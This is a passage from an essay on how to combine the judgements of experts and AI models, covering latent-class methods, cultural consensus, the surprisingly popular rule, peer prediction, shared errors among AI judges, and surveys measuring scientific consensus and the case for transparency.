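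Differences in difficulty cause a deeper problem. Suppose half the X-rays are so easy that all three doctors get them right, and the other half are so hard that all three guess. Each doctor is then right 75 per cent of the time, and each pair agrees 75 per cent of the time. The calculation for the three doctors would put their competence at 85 per cent, because it treats their agreement on easy X-rays as a sign of general skill. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) deals with this by also estimating how hard each item is, how well it separates good judges from bad ones, and how easy it is to guess.

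The method also assumes that the truth is one of a few categories, which is false when judges rate something that varies continuously, such as the quality of an essay. *AGORA* (2026) presents an alternative method for panels of AI judges and proves that, given enough items, it beats a plain average of the ratings wherever Dawid and Skene's method does.

### Cultural consensus theory

An anthropologist who asks villagers about local diseases doesn't know the answers or which villagers know them. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) sets out a model for estimating both at once. When asked about tennis, people who play it will agree with one another more than others do, because they know the game.

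In the model, a person's competence D is the probability that she knows an answer rather than guessing it. If a question has L options, she gets it right with probability

D + (1 − D)/L.

For example, someone with a competence of 0.7 should get 76 per cent on a test with five options per question, 70 per cent from knowledge and 6 from lucky guesses. For yes-or-no questions D equals 2p − 1, so it is the same as the doctors' a. D cannot be negative in the model, which excludes the mirror-image solution by assumption.

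Romney and colleagues also assume that a single answer key applies to everyone, that people answer independently, and that each person's competence is the same on every question. Researchers can partly check the first assumption. If some people's answers are negatively correlated, those people probably don't share a body of knowledge, and the model shouldn't be used. When the assumptions hold and the subject is familiar, as few as four people can be enough.

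One of their examples comes from James Boster, who led Aguaruna people through gardens and asked them to name each manioc plant. The people who agreed most with others also gave the most consistent answers when he asked again. This supports his view that they agreed because they knew the plants. He also found that women knew more than men.

The name of a plant is a convention, so the answer that knowledgeable people share is the correct one, but they can share a false belief about what the plant does. The University of Manchester's *Cultural consensus analysis* recommends the method for subjects such as the medicinal uses of plants. If everybody in a village has learned that a certain leaf cures fever, the model will give them all high competence scores and return "cures fever" as the right answer, whether or not the leaf works. That is acceptable in anthropology, where the aim is to find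 out what a culture holds to be true, but a high competence score shows only that a person has learned what the group teaches.

### Weighting AI models by their agreement

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, applied the same idea to AI models. They estimated the accuracy of several models from how their answers matched, much as in the example of the three doctors. They then gave each model the weight

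log [(K − 1) × x / (1 − x)],

where x is its estimated accuracy and K is the number of options. If errors are independent and the accuracies are correct, no other way of combining the answers does better.

In tests of 16 panels of four models on three sets of questions, these weights beat a majority vote in 47 of the 48 cases. The panels of the strongest models gained little. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, weighting raised accuracy from 89.3 to 90.4 per cent, still below the best single model's 91.0. Panels of weaker models sometimes gained far more. The method has to assume that no model does worse than chance.

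Kohli got less encouraging results from the nine models whose votes together were worth about two independent ones. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7 per cent, compared with 72.0 for a majority vote. On three other sets of questions, it scored 0.8 points higher than the majority vote, the same, and 0.1 points lower. Kohli also weighted the models by their accuracy on questions with known answers, but this barely helped. The best result from either method closed only 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

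I suspect the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Weighting helps when judges differ in quality, but it can do little when they are about equally good and make the same mistakes.

### Judges who weight one another

All these methods need the same people to answer many questions of the same kind, but a contested question may be the only one of its kind. In *Rational Consensus in Science and Society* (1981), the philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner proposed basing the weights on the judges' ratings of one another instead.

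Each judge divides a total weight of 1 among all the judges, including herself, according to how much she trusts them on the question. She then replaces her estimate with the weighted average of everybody's estimates, and they all repeat this until the estimates stop changing. Suppose three economists give the chance of a recession as 90, 50 and 10 per cent:

| Economist | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | First estimate | After one round | After two rounds |
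|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 90% | 66% | 61% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 50% | 58% | 60% |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 10% | 50% | 58% |

The estimates converge on 60 per cent, which is the average of the first estimates with weights of 0.5 for A and 0.25 each for B and C. A has half the influence because the others respect her. The group always converges if everyone gives everyone else some weight, however little, but never if it is split into two camps that give each other no weight.

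It isn't obvious why the economists should average more than once. After one round, B has already taken A's opinion into account as much as she thinks it deserves. Lehrer and Wagner argued that if she still gives A some weight but refuses to move further, she is acting as if A deserved none. But she can reply that A's new estimate contains no new information about the economy, because it only reflects opinions she has already counted.

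Averaging also wastes evidence. Suppose two economists both start by putting the chance of a recession at 50 per cent, and each raises it to 80 per cent after seeing separate information. Each has evidence that favours a recession by 4 to 1. Together the evidence favours it by 16 to 1, which makes the chance about 94 per cent, but any average of their estimates is still 80 per cent.

Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a related flaw in arithmetic averages, which don't respond to new evidence as Bayes's rule requires. Suppose two people put the chance of a recession at 80 and 20 per cent, and both then see a figure that is four times more likely if a recession is coming than if one isn't. They move to 94 and 50 per cent, which average 72. But updating their original average of 50 per cent would give 80. Geometric averaging, which here means multiplying the two people's odds and taking the square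 root, avoids this inconsistency.

The most serious objection to Lehrer and Wagner's model is that its weights come from the members' opinions of each other. The model shows what those opinions commit the members to, but the opinions may be wrong, and nothing in the model corrects them. A group of astrologers who respect one another would converge as smoothly as a group of economists.

### Answers that are more popular than people predict

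Dražen Prelec, a behavioural scientist at MIT, found something else to ask judges about, namely how other people will answer. His "Bayesian truth serum", published in 2004, was a way to reward honesty when nobody can check the answers. Each person answers a question and predicts what share of people will give each answer. Predictions earn points for accuracy, and an answer earns

log (actual share / predicted share).

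If 30 per cent of people give an answer and the average prediction was 20 per cent, that answer scores about 0.41. The other answer, which 70 per cent give against an average prediction of 80 per cent, scores −0.13. People can expect a higher score for answering honestly because they reasonably treat their own opinion as a small piece of evidence about what others think, so they expect it to be more common than people who don't hold it will predict.

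In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) turned this way of paying people into a way of finding the answer. Their rule is to choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted. When they asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people said yes, because it is a large and famous city. The capital is Harrisburg. People who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while people who said no expected to be in the minority. As a result, fewer people said yes than the group had predicted, so the surprisingly popular answer was no.

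Prelec and colleagues explain the idea by treating each person's answer as the toss of a biased coin. Suppose 90 per cent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60 per cent would say yes if it weren't. Everybody knows both figures and starts out thinking the two cases equally likely. Someone who leans towards yes then puts the chance that it is the capital at 60 per cent, and predicts that 78 per cent of people will say yes. Someone who leans towards no puts the chance at 20 per cent and predicts 66 per cent. If Philadelphia isn't the capital, 60 per cent say yes, which is below the average prediction of about 73 per cent, so the rule picks no. If it is the capital, 90 per cent say yes, which is above the average prediction of about 77 per cent, so the rule picks yes. With enough people the rule finds the right answer in both cases, whereas a majority vote gives yes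 in both.

Asking people how confident they are doesn't solve the problem. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions. On each, two-thirds of people answer yes, all with 67 per cent confidence, and the rest answer no, all with 83 per cent confidence. The correct answer is no to one question and yes to the other, so no method that uses only votes and confidence can get both right, even if everyone reasons perfectly.

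Their experiments covered 490 items. Participants answered questions about US state capitals and general knowledge, dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were malignant, and art professionals and laypeople guessed the prices of twentieth-century artworks. Overall, the rule made 21 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote, with 48 per cent fewer on state capitals but only 14 per cent fewer on general knowledge.

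The artworks show how a majority vote can lose knowledge that the voters have. Most art is cheap, so a sensible person who doesn't recognise a painting guesses a low price. For a work worth $100,000, an average professional had a 30 per cent chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10 per cent of the time. Each member had already allowed for the rarity of expensive works, so the vote counted that rarity once per member. The surprisingly popular rule in effect needed only about 25 per cent of the votes to call a work expensive.

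### How well the rule has held up

The rule depends on better-informed people knowing that others lack their information. As Prelec told Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, "In the majority of cases the expert knows what the non-expert will think." That is plausible for state capitals, where someone who knows about Harrisburg can easily see why others would say Philadelphia, but less plausible for forecasts, where nobody has yet seen the answer.

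Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, tested the rule on forecasts in three studies whose plans they had registered in advance. They compared it with a majority vote and with the forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight:

| Forecasts and forecasters | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular rule | FiveThirtyEight |
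|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| The same games, top fifth on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 110 US elections, everyone | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| The same elections, self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% | 86.4% |
| The same elections, perfect score on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| 465 basketball games, mostly keen fans | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

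The rule did slightly better than a vote among people who had shown they knew the subject, but worse than a vote among people who only thought they knew it. Most of these differences amount to a few games or elections, so luck could easily explain them. Identifying the experts also required a quiz with known answers.

Accounts of an earlier study's results conflict. According to the abstract of *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, the rule beat every alternative, including the most common answer among knowledgeable participants. Rutchick and colleagues, however, describe the study as finding the rule worse than that answer.

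Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, extended the rule to rankings. They had 720 people compare countries by population, films by earnings or paintings by price, four at a time. People's own choices of the top item were about as bad as random guesses, and so were their predictions of other people's choices. Combining the two worked much better than using either alone, and better than standard voting rules that ignore predictions. However, the researchers asked only for rough predictions and used 15 questions with known answers to learn how to turn these into numbers, so this version of the rule did need a small answer key.

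The rule has done badly for AI models so far. Ai and colleagues simulated four judges who were right between 60 and 90 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions. A majority vote was right 85 per cent of the time and the surprisingly popular rule 80 per cent. Ai and colleagues suggest that AI models have less of the systematic bias that the rule corrects in people. But the simulated judges made independent errors, so there was no shared bias to correct. The researchers also calculated the judges' predictions from how their answers usually matched, instead of asking for them, so a judge who knew that a question was a trap could not show it.

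I think the rule is riskiest on the questions where people most want to use it. Suppose 3 per cent of scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, and scientists guess on average that 2 per cent do. The rule then selects denial, because it is more popular than predicted. The theory excludes this by assuming that people know how the votes would split in each case, but real people have to guess and may well underestimate a fringe. Campaigners could also exploit the rule by predicting very little support for the answer they favour. Prelec and colleagues recommend discouraging this with the truth serum's payments, though these would have to outweigh what a campaigner gains from winning. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) adapts the rule for voters who care about the outcome.

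### Paying judges for agreement

The truth serum is a form of peer prediction, a family of schemes that pay each judge according to how her report compares with other judges' reports. In the simplest version, two inspectors visit the same restaurants and each earns $1 whenever they agree about whether a kitchen is clean. If both are honest and each is right 80 per cent of the time, they agree on 68 per cent of the kitchens and each earns an average of 68 cents a visit.

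But they could both report "clean" every time and earn $1 a visit without looking. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium because neither inspector can gain by changing only her own reports, and the reports contain no information about the kitchens.

Later schemes have better guarantees. One pays inspectors when they agree about the same restaurant and subtracts a payment when they agree about different ones. Inspectors who always report "clean" agree in both comparisons and earn nothing. If half the restaurants are clean, honest inspectors agree about the same restaurant 68 per cent of the time and about different restaurants 50 per cent of the time, so they earn 18 cents on average.

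Even this scheme can fail, because it rewards inspectors for reporting something they both observe, and the name on the sign is easier to observe than the dirt. Suppose the inspectors call a kitchen clean whenever the restaurant's name starts with a letter in the first half of the alphabet, and about half the names do. They always agree when they report on the same restaurant and agree half the time when they report on different ones, so they earn 50 cents.

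### Errors that every judge shares

Honest judges can go wrong in the same way without any payment. Suppose the three doctors all learned from a textbook that mistakes the growth plates in children's bones for fractures, so that its method gives the wrong answer for 10 per cent of the X-rays. The doctors follow the method correctly 90, 80 and 75 per cent of the time, and they slip independently. The three pairs of doctors will then agree on 74, 70 and 65 per cent of the X-rays, exactly as before, and the calculation will again put the doctors' competences at 90, 80 and 75 per cent, although they are right only 82, 74 and 70 per cent of the time.

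Adding a fourth doctor would not expose the problem if she learned from the same book, because all six agreement rates would still fit perfectly. The calculation would be scoring the doctors against the textbook's answers rather than the correct ones. Asking the doctors to predict each other's answers would not help either, since none of them knows that the book is wrong. If every judge gives the same answer, that answer can't be less popular than people predicted, so the surprisingly popular rule never overturns a unanimous error.

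All nine AI models in Kohli's panel were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of these mistakes came from the models' tendency to label sentences as contradictory when people found no contradiction.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that better judges can make this worse. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right on 91 to 93 per cent of one set of comparisons, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. They were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges by Kohli's formula. Adding five much weaker models to a panel of six leading ones raised its number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8, because the weak models made different mistakes. Yet the majority's accuracy rose only from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent,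 while the three leading models on their own reached 93.3 per cent.

Choosing judges who usually disagree, as the Community Notes system on the social network X tries to do, makes a shared error less likely but can't rule one out. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure the judges' accuracy, find their shared mistakes and choose a voting method. That is good advice where such examples exist. For a contested question, the examples have to come from other questions, and these may not reveal the shared error. The doctors could pass any number of tests on adults' X-rays without revealing the error their textbook had taught them about children's.

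## Transparent aggregation and opaque authority

The three doctors who learned from the same faulty textbook could not have found the fault by comparing their answers. Someone who knew how children's bones grow could have spotted it quickly, but only if the doctors had explained what they were looking for. Outsiders can catch some of the errors that judges share if they can see how the judges reached their verdict.

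Transparent aggregation combines judgements in a way outsiders can inspect. An opaque authority issues verdicts without showing the judgements, reasons or disagreement behind them. Most decision-making bodies fall in between. For example, anyone can find out who may sit on a jury, how many votes a conviction takes and how to appeal, but usually not what the jurors said to each other.

### What a panel can publish

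Suppose nine scientists tell a government that a pesticide is killing bees. They could publish six things, each of which lets outsiders check something different:

- Who was eligible to judge, and who chose them. A reader can then find out whether the manufacturer pays any of them.
- What each of them concluded. Nine votes to none is much better evidence than five to four.
- Their reasons. If all nine relied on one field study, their agreement adds little to the study.
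- The rule that turned nine judgements into one verdict.
- The dissent, in the dissenters' own words, so that readers can see whether anybody answered it.
- How to appeal. Someone with new data needs to know who will look at it.

A public list of signatories can mislead if it doesn't show how many people could have signed and didn't. The Discovery Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against Darwin's theory, has published the names of more than a thousand scientists who doubt it. Vickers and colleagues point out that the signatories include surgeons, mathematicians and civil engineers. If "scientist" is defined that broadly, the world has at least 10 million, so a thousand doubters are compatible with 99.99 per cent agreement.

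### One set of opinions, two verdicts

The rule for combining the judges' views sometimes decides the verdict. Of Ann, Bob and Carol, the three judges whose majority views contradicted one another, two think the defendant did the act and two think the act is illegal, but only Ann thinks both. If they vote on whether he broke the law, they acquit him two to one. If they vote on the two premises and draw the conclusion from the results, they convict him, because each premise passes two to one. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A chair who knows the judges' views can get either verdict by choosing the rule.

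In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no cleverer way of counting removes the problem. They looked for a rule that meets four conditions:

- It works whatever the judges think, as long as each judge is consistent.
- The group's verdicts are consistent too, and for every statement the group accepts either the statement or its denial.
- Every judge counts equally.
- The verdict on a statement depends only on the votes on that statement, and in the same way for all statements.

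No rule can meet all four conditions when two or more judges consider two separate premises and a conclusion that follows only from both. The last two conditions mean that the group's verdict on a statement depends only on how many judges accept it. Of Ann, Bob and Carol, two accept "he did it", two accept "it is illegal", and two accept "he didn't break the law". If two votes are enough, the group accepts all three statements, which contradict one another. If two votes are not enough, the group rejects all three, so it must hold that he didn't do it, that it is legal, and that he broke the law, which is also a contradiction.

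Every group that rules on connected questions therefore has to give up at least one of these conditions. Voting only on the premises drops the last condition, because nobody counts the votes on the conclusion. Requiring a very large majority sometimes leaves the group without a verdict. Letting the chair decide everything gives up equality among the members.

The choice also affects how often the group is right. Suppose each of 101 judges is right about each premise 65 per cent of the time, their errors are independent, and the defendant broke the law. If they vote on the premises, they convict him more than 99 per cent of the time. If they vote on the conclusion, they convict him about 6 per cent of the time, because each judge is right about both premises only 42 per cent of the time. A court that particularly wants to avoid convicting innocent people might still prefer to vote on the conclusion,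 since that rule makes acquittal more likely. But someone who hears only "not guilty" can't tell how much the verdict depended on the evidence and how much on the voting rule.

### Panels that hide their disagreement

The geneticists who hid their differences over radiation in 1956 recommended that people receive, on average, no more than 10 roentgens of man-made radiation to the reproductive organs by the age of 30. A reader couldn't tell whether they all thought this dose acceptable or had settled on a number everyone could sign.

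John Beatty's 2006 account of the episode relies on the idea of joint acceptance. Once people have let a statement stand as their group's position, they feel bound not to contradict it in public, whether or not they believe it. This makes masked disagreement hard to detect, because the people who know about it have agreed to keep quiet. According to Miller, Beatty also argues that even a sincere consensus may show only that researchers trust one another's results, not that anyone has rigorously tested the theory. A list of names under a statement doesn't help an outsider judge whether that trust is justified.

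The consensus conferences of the US National Institutes of Health were much more open. A panel of people with no declared position on the question heard evidence in public for two days, drafted a statement, largely overnight, and read it to the audience for comment before meeting the press. In January 1997 one such panel considered whether all women in their forties should have regular mammograms. It concluded that the evidence didn't justify recommending this, and that each woman should decide for herself. Two members disagreed and wrote a minority report. The US Senate then voted 98 to 0 for a resolution supporting mammograms at that age, though its vote provided little or no evidence about their benefits. In March the National Cancer Institute recommended them.

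Miriam Solomon complains that these conferences usually came too early or too late. She also argues that science advances mainly through new research rather than discussion, so a conference can publicise a conclusion and make it look legitimate but can do little to establish it. Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel replied by distinguishing "academic" consensus, on questions internal to science, from "interface" consensus, on questions that arise when people have to use the science. They add that a panel can explain how it got from the evidence to its advice, and that pooling the data can't provide this explanation.

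The mammogram panel fits their description. Its members had to weigh a small chance of preventing a death against many false alarms, and no trial could settle how to do that. A woman who minded false alarms less than they did could read their reasoning and choose differently. But the minority report helped her in the same way, so this is a reason to publish the reasoning rather than to reach agreement.

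### Asking the scientists

Flater notes that people seldom measure scientific consensus across a whole population of scientists. They usually take it from a committee's statement or from gatekeepers. Gatekeepers may then judge new evidence by whether it fits the consensus, which protects the consensus from correction.

In June 2023 a group of 30 philosophers and social scientists invited 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries to answer the one-question survey about the cause of COVID-19. Most of the group emailed colleagues at their own institutions. The question was how far the scientists agreed that science had put the viral cause of the disease "beyond reasonable doubt", with five possible responses from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". After four weeks the group had 6,807 replies, a response rate of 33.9 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the leading survey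 of scientists on climate change. Of those who replied, 93.2 per cent agreed or strongly agreed.

Vickers and colleagues explain that they counted people as scientists only if they had a university or institute post and a doctorate or equivalent in physics, chemistry, biology, earth sciences or health sciences. They left out geography and psychology departments, and scientists who work in industry. They registered their plan in advance and listed where they departed from it, such as choosing a less controversial statement. They also published their data and code.

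The votes were secret. Each scientist received a single-use token that recorded only a field and an institution, so an entry in the data reads something like "Hyderabad, Earth Scientist, Disagree". The researchers excluded groups of fewer than ten scientists in the same field at the same institution, because a unanimous vote in such a small group would reveal how everyone in it had voted. The software engineers could see who had voted while the survey was open, but they deleted the tokens when it closed.

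This arrangement helps protect scientists who doubt a popular view from losing their jobs over it. But nobody can ask the 460 or so people who didn't agree for their reasons, or find out whether any of them has a financial interest in the answer.

Readers can also use the published figures to look for weaknesses. When 4,505 scientists had replied, agreement stood at 95.2 per cent. The 2,302 who replied later brought it down to 93.2 per cent, so only about 89 per cent of them must have agreed. If the scientists who never replied were like the late ones, agreement among everyone invited would be nearer 91 per cent. Vickers and colleagues give a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, but that covers only chance variation in sampling, not the two-thirds who didn't answer or the fact that most of the institutions joined through philosophers who already knew each other.

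### The outlier in Argentina

At CONICET, Argentina's main public research organisation, only 78 per cent agreed. Vickers and colleagues doubted that Argentine scientists were so sceptical about viruses. They suspected that the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt", which can sound awkward in Spanish, had lowered the figure. The local organiser had also introduced herself as a philosopher, so some scientists may have thought she was testing their grasp of the theory of knowledge.

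In December 2023 they emailed 577 CONICET scientists a new statement, which translates as "Scientific evidence shows us that COVID-19 is caused by a virus." Of the 143 who replied, 127 strongly agreed, 15 agreed and one was neutral. Agreement had risen from 78 to over 99 per cent.

This makes unusual scepticism about the virus unlikely, but it doesn't show which explanation was right. The new statement is arguably weaker as well as clearer, and fewer people answered. To isolate the effect of the wording, the researchers would have had to randomly send half the scientists the old statement and the other half the new one. They kept the 78 per cent in the overall result, reasoning that any large international survey will have local problems like this. Institutions with suspiciously high agreement would not have been surveyed again, so correcting only the low scores would have biased the total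 upwards.

The exact wording is easily lost when results are reported outside the journal. Durham University's *Professor Peter Vickers uncovers new method to measure global scientific consensus* reports that 93.2 per cent agreed that COVID-19 "is caused by a virus". It leaves out "beyond reasonable doubt", the words that may have lowered agreement in Argentina by 20 points.

### What a figure below 95 per cent means

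Halfway through the survey, agreement about COVID-19 was above the 95 per cent that Vickers's rule requires, but by the end it had fallen below that. Missing the threshold doesn't make a claim doubtful under his rule, but it is awkward that such a secure claim fell short.

Vickers and colleagues offer several explanations. Some scientists choose "neutral" when they would rather not answer. Others have learned from Popper to regard nothing in science as beyond reasonable doubt. One said that a virus triggers COVID-19 but that lifestyle and other illnesses help cause it. A few people enjoy being contrary, and a few don't read the question. Some may also have chosen "strongly disagree" because it was the first option on the screen.

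A single percentage also depends on how researchers calculate it. They can count neutral votes or drop them, and can count a strong opinion once or twice. Those two choices alone produce four possible scores. Vickers and colleagues think "That's a bad question" would be a reasonable reply to someone who asks whether health scientists have reached 95 per cent agreement.

They propose using the COVID-19 result as a baseline. If about 93 per cent is what overwhelming agreement looks like in this kind of survey, then a similar survey about climate change needn't score any higher to show a solid consensus. This is sensible, but one baseline isn't enough for a test of truth. It shows that a well-established claim can score 93 per cent, but not how often a false claim would. Researchers would also need scores for claims that scientists once accepted and later abandoned, but nobody ran this survey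 decades ago, when scientists still accepted such claims.

The result also depends on whom they ask. In *Does a distant alien world harbor promising signs of life?* (2026), the psychologist John Cook objects that surveying too many kinds of scientist can undermine the result, since climate scientists agree about climate change more than earth scientists in general do. Vickers replies that a narrow pool may be biased and may miss minority views that later prevail. Including many fields did no visible harm on the COVID-19 question, where 93.5 per cent of the physicists agreed, slightly more than the average. Answers to other questions may depend more on who is asked. The *Big Mysteries Survey* (2026) compares the views of 85 scientists at a conference on black holes with those of 1,675 readers of *Physics Magazine* and members of the American Physical Society. The two groups gave very similar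 answers on some topics and very different ones on others. Since neither is simply the right group to ask, a pollster who reports what "physicists think" should specify which physicists were surveyed.

### Polling astrobiologists

The group at Durham has since become the Centre for Scientific Community Opinion Polling and Evaluation (C-SCOPE). Linköping University (2025), one of the partners, reported that the centre was still seeking permanent funding. C-SCOPE has provisional agreements with more than 80 institutions. According to its *Who are we?* page, a group of 116 scientists tests each survey before it goes out, and Naomi Oreskes advises the centre.

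Its early surveys have mostly concerned life on other planets. In 2024 Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues, in *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life*, asked astrobiologists whether at least basic life is likely to exist somewhere beyond the earth. Of the 521 who replied, 86.6 per cent agreed and fewer than 2 per cent disagreed. The low disagreement matters because 86.6 per cent agreement could also have come with 13.4 per cent strong disagreement, which few people would call a consensus.

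Nobody has observed life beyond Earth, so this is strong agreement on thin evidence. Vickers and colleagues use an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change chart that bases confidence on both agreement and evidence, and conclude that "moderate" confidence is justified. A reviewer objected that there was effectively no evidence. In response, the researchers asked four people at an astrobiology centre in Edinburgh to rate the evidence, including indirect evidence. The four gave it 7 out of 10 after about 20 minutes' discussion, which is hardly an independent check on what astrobiologists think.

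The same study also surveyed 534 scientists from other fields, and 88.4 per cent of them agreed. Vickers and colleagues take this as a sign that astrobiology doesn't simply attract optimists. But by Aviezer Tucker's test, which compares experts with similar people who lack the expertise, the result also counts against treating the astrobiologists' agreement as special knowledge. They seem to believe in alien life for much the same reasons as other scientists.

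In 2025 scientists twice announced possible signs of life. One team reported traces of gases in the atmosphere of K2-18b, a planet orbiting another star, that living things produce on earth. Five months later NASA described a rock on Mars with spots of a kind that microbes often make. Vickers, Cowie and colleagues, in *Surveys of the scientific community on possible detection of extraterrestrial life*, asked astrobiologists soon after each announcement whether scientists had "probably" found life:

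| Response | K2-18b (496 replies) | Mars rock (424 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 35.1% | 11.1% |
| Disagree | 30.2% | 33.5% |
| Neutral | 28.0% | 40.3% |
| Agree | 6.3% | 13.0% |
| Strongly agree | 0.4% | 2.1% |

The main difference is that far fewer astrobiologists flatly rejected the claim about Mars than the one about K2-18b, which the share who agreed doesn't show. To sum up each column, the researchers turned the responses into probabilities, from 5 per cent for "strongly disagree" to 95 per cent for "strongly agree", with "neutral" as 50 per cent. The averages are 28 per cent for K2-18b and 41 per cent for Mars.

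Those averages depend heavily on what "neutral" means. If the neutral scientists were declining to answer rather than reporting even odds, they should not be counted, and the averages fall to about 20 and 35 per cent. Astrobiologists are still more impressed by the rock, so the comparison is more reliable than either number. Readers can do this calculation only because the researchers published every row.

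The researchers plan to repeat both surveys in 2028. Vickers (2026), in *Could it be aliens?*, denies that the centre wants to replace evidence with polling or "to treat majority opinion as truth". The polls can show what scientists think, which people often get wrong. They can't show whether the scientists have good reasons, because a survey that takes ten seconds to answer doesn't collect their reasons.

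### Arguments against openness

The philosopher Stephen John argued in 2018 that openness can destroy trust in scientists who deserve it. Many people have a false idea of how science works. They may imagine, for example, that honest scientists never argue about how to present their data. When they see scientists at work, they mistake ordinary practice for misconduct.

John's main example is the 2009 theft of emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia. In one email, Phil Jones described using a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in temperatures estimated from certain tree rings, which stopped matching thermometer readings around 1960, and Jones had used thermometer readings for the later years of a graph. Many readers concluded that he had concealed a fall in global temperatures. An independent review in 2010 found no reason to doubt the scientists' honesty,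 but called the graph misleading because it didn't make clear how he had joined the two kinds of data.

John is probably right about why the emails did so much damage. But the review's criticism supports openness, since a plain caption in 1999, when Jones made the graph, would have left much less to expose. John's argument also assumes that the scientists deserve trust. A member of the public who doesn't yet know whether they do can't tell John's honest experts from scientists working for a tobacco company, who would also want their emails kept private.

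In a 2021 essay, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen worries about what openness does to experts, who often have reasons that only other experts can follow. An experienced nurse, for instance, may sense that a baby is about to become seriously ill before any measurement shows it. If her hospital makes her justify each call to a doctor in terms that an administrator will accept, she may make up a respectable reason. Onora O'Neill had already warned that demands for transparency encourage this kind of deception. Nguyen adds that the nurse may instead stay honest and stop acting on what she can't explain, and then the hospital loses the skill it hired her for. He accepts that outside scrutiny also catches bias and corruption, so he sees a trade-off rather than a case for secrecy.

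The US Federal Reserve provides some evidence about this trade-off. Its interest-rate committee had long recorded its meetings, but most members didn't know that anyone kept the transcripts. In 1993 it agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat later found that inexperienced members conformed more but also prepared better, and judged that the benefits were probably larger than the harm. Secret votes with published reasons might keep some of the benefits of both secrecy and openness, though in a small committee colleagues can often guess who wrote what.

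A closed source can also be more reliable than an open one. For example, a laboratory might refuse to reveal how it dates paintings, but correctly date 95 of 100 paintings whose ages a museum already knows. For the next painting, the museum should trust the laboratory over a poll of 200 visitors, even if the museum can read every visitor's vote and reasons.

But the museum needs some openness even here. It has to know that the laboratory couldn't look up the answers and that the 100 results include all the failures. If the next painting comes from a country not represented in the record, the museum also needs to know whether the method works for paintings from there, which the record alone can't show. Contested questions usually raise the same problem, because the source's record has to come from other questions. A closed source is therefore most trustworthy when somebody can keep checking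 its answers, which is also when people least need consensus.

### How people react to agreement and disagreement

Publishing a consensus doesn't persuade people as much as its supporters might hope. In 2024 Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues reported an experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries. They told some participants that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. This corrected participants' estimates of scientific agreement by almost half a standard deviation, but their own belief in climate change rose by about a tenth of a standard deviation or less, and their support for public action didn't directly increase. Adding that 88 per cent of climate scientists call the situation a crisis made no further difference. The message worked better on people who had underestimated the agreement, including those on the political right, so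 it didn't polarise opinion.

Telling people what experts think can have more effect when they have badly misjudged it. In a Czech study published in 2022, Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues found that about 90 per cent of doctors trusted the COVID-19 vaccines, while most of the public thought only half did. Telling people the true figure raised vaccination by around four percentage points, and the increase lasted for months.

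Eldadi, Tenenbaum and Loeb (2025), in *Surveys on the Existence of Extraterrestrial Intelligent Life*, tried something similar with C-SCOPE's finding that 58.2 per cent of astrobiologists think intelligent life probably exists elsewhere. Their 6,114 participants were mostly well educated and interested in science, and 95 per cent already believed that intelligent life exists elsewhere. Among the 5,106 who could correctly recall the experts' figure afterwards, belief hardly changed. The share who said that intelligent life "definitely" exists fell from 60.5 to 55.7 per cent.

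Eldadi and colleagues see this as resistance to expert opinion, but the participants may have had little reason to change their answers. They had guessed that about 68 per cent of experts believed in intelligent aliens, so the true figure was only ten points lower than they expected. It also came from experts who have no direct evidence. Participants who did change their answers became less certain, which is the right direction. Since every participant saw the figure, the study had no comparison group to show how much answers drift when people are asked the same question twice.

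In a 2020 review of experiments on scientific uncertainty, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that reports of experts disagreeing tended to reduce belief or trust, but giving a range or a margin of error did not. A panel divided over a number might therefore do better to publish the range of its members' estimates than to announce that they disagree, as long as it doesn't trim the range to look more united.

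People may trust a source more for admitting bad news. In experiments in Denmark and the United States that Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues published in 2021, openness about a COVID-19 vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered their trust without making them more willing to take the vaccine. An official who wants the highest possible uptake this month might prefer to keep quiet about the drawbacks, but that would reduce the trust that the next campaign needs.

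None of these experiments measures whether openness leads people to the truth. A message that persuades everyone would mislead everyone if the consensus were wrong, and a reader who isn't persuaded by a poll with little evidence behind it may be reasoning well.

### Somebody has to look

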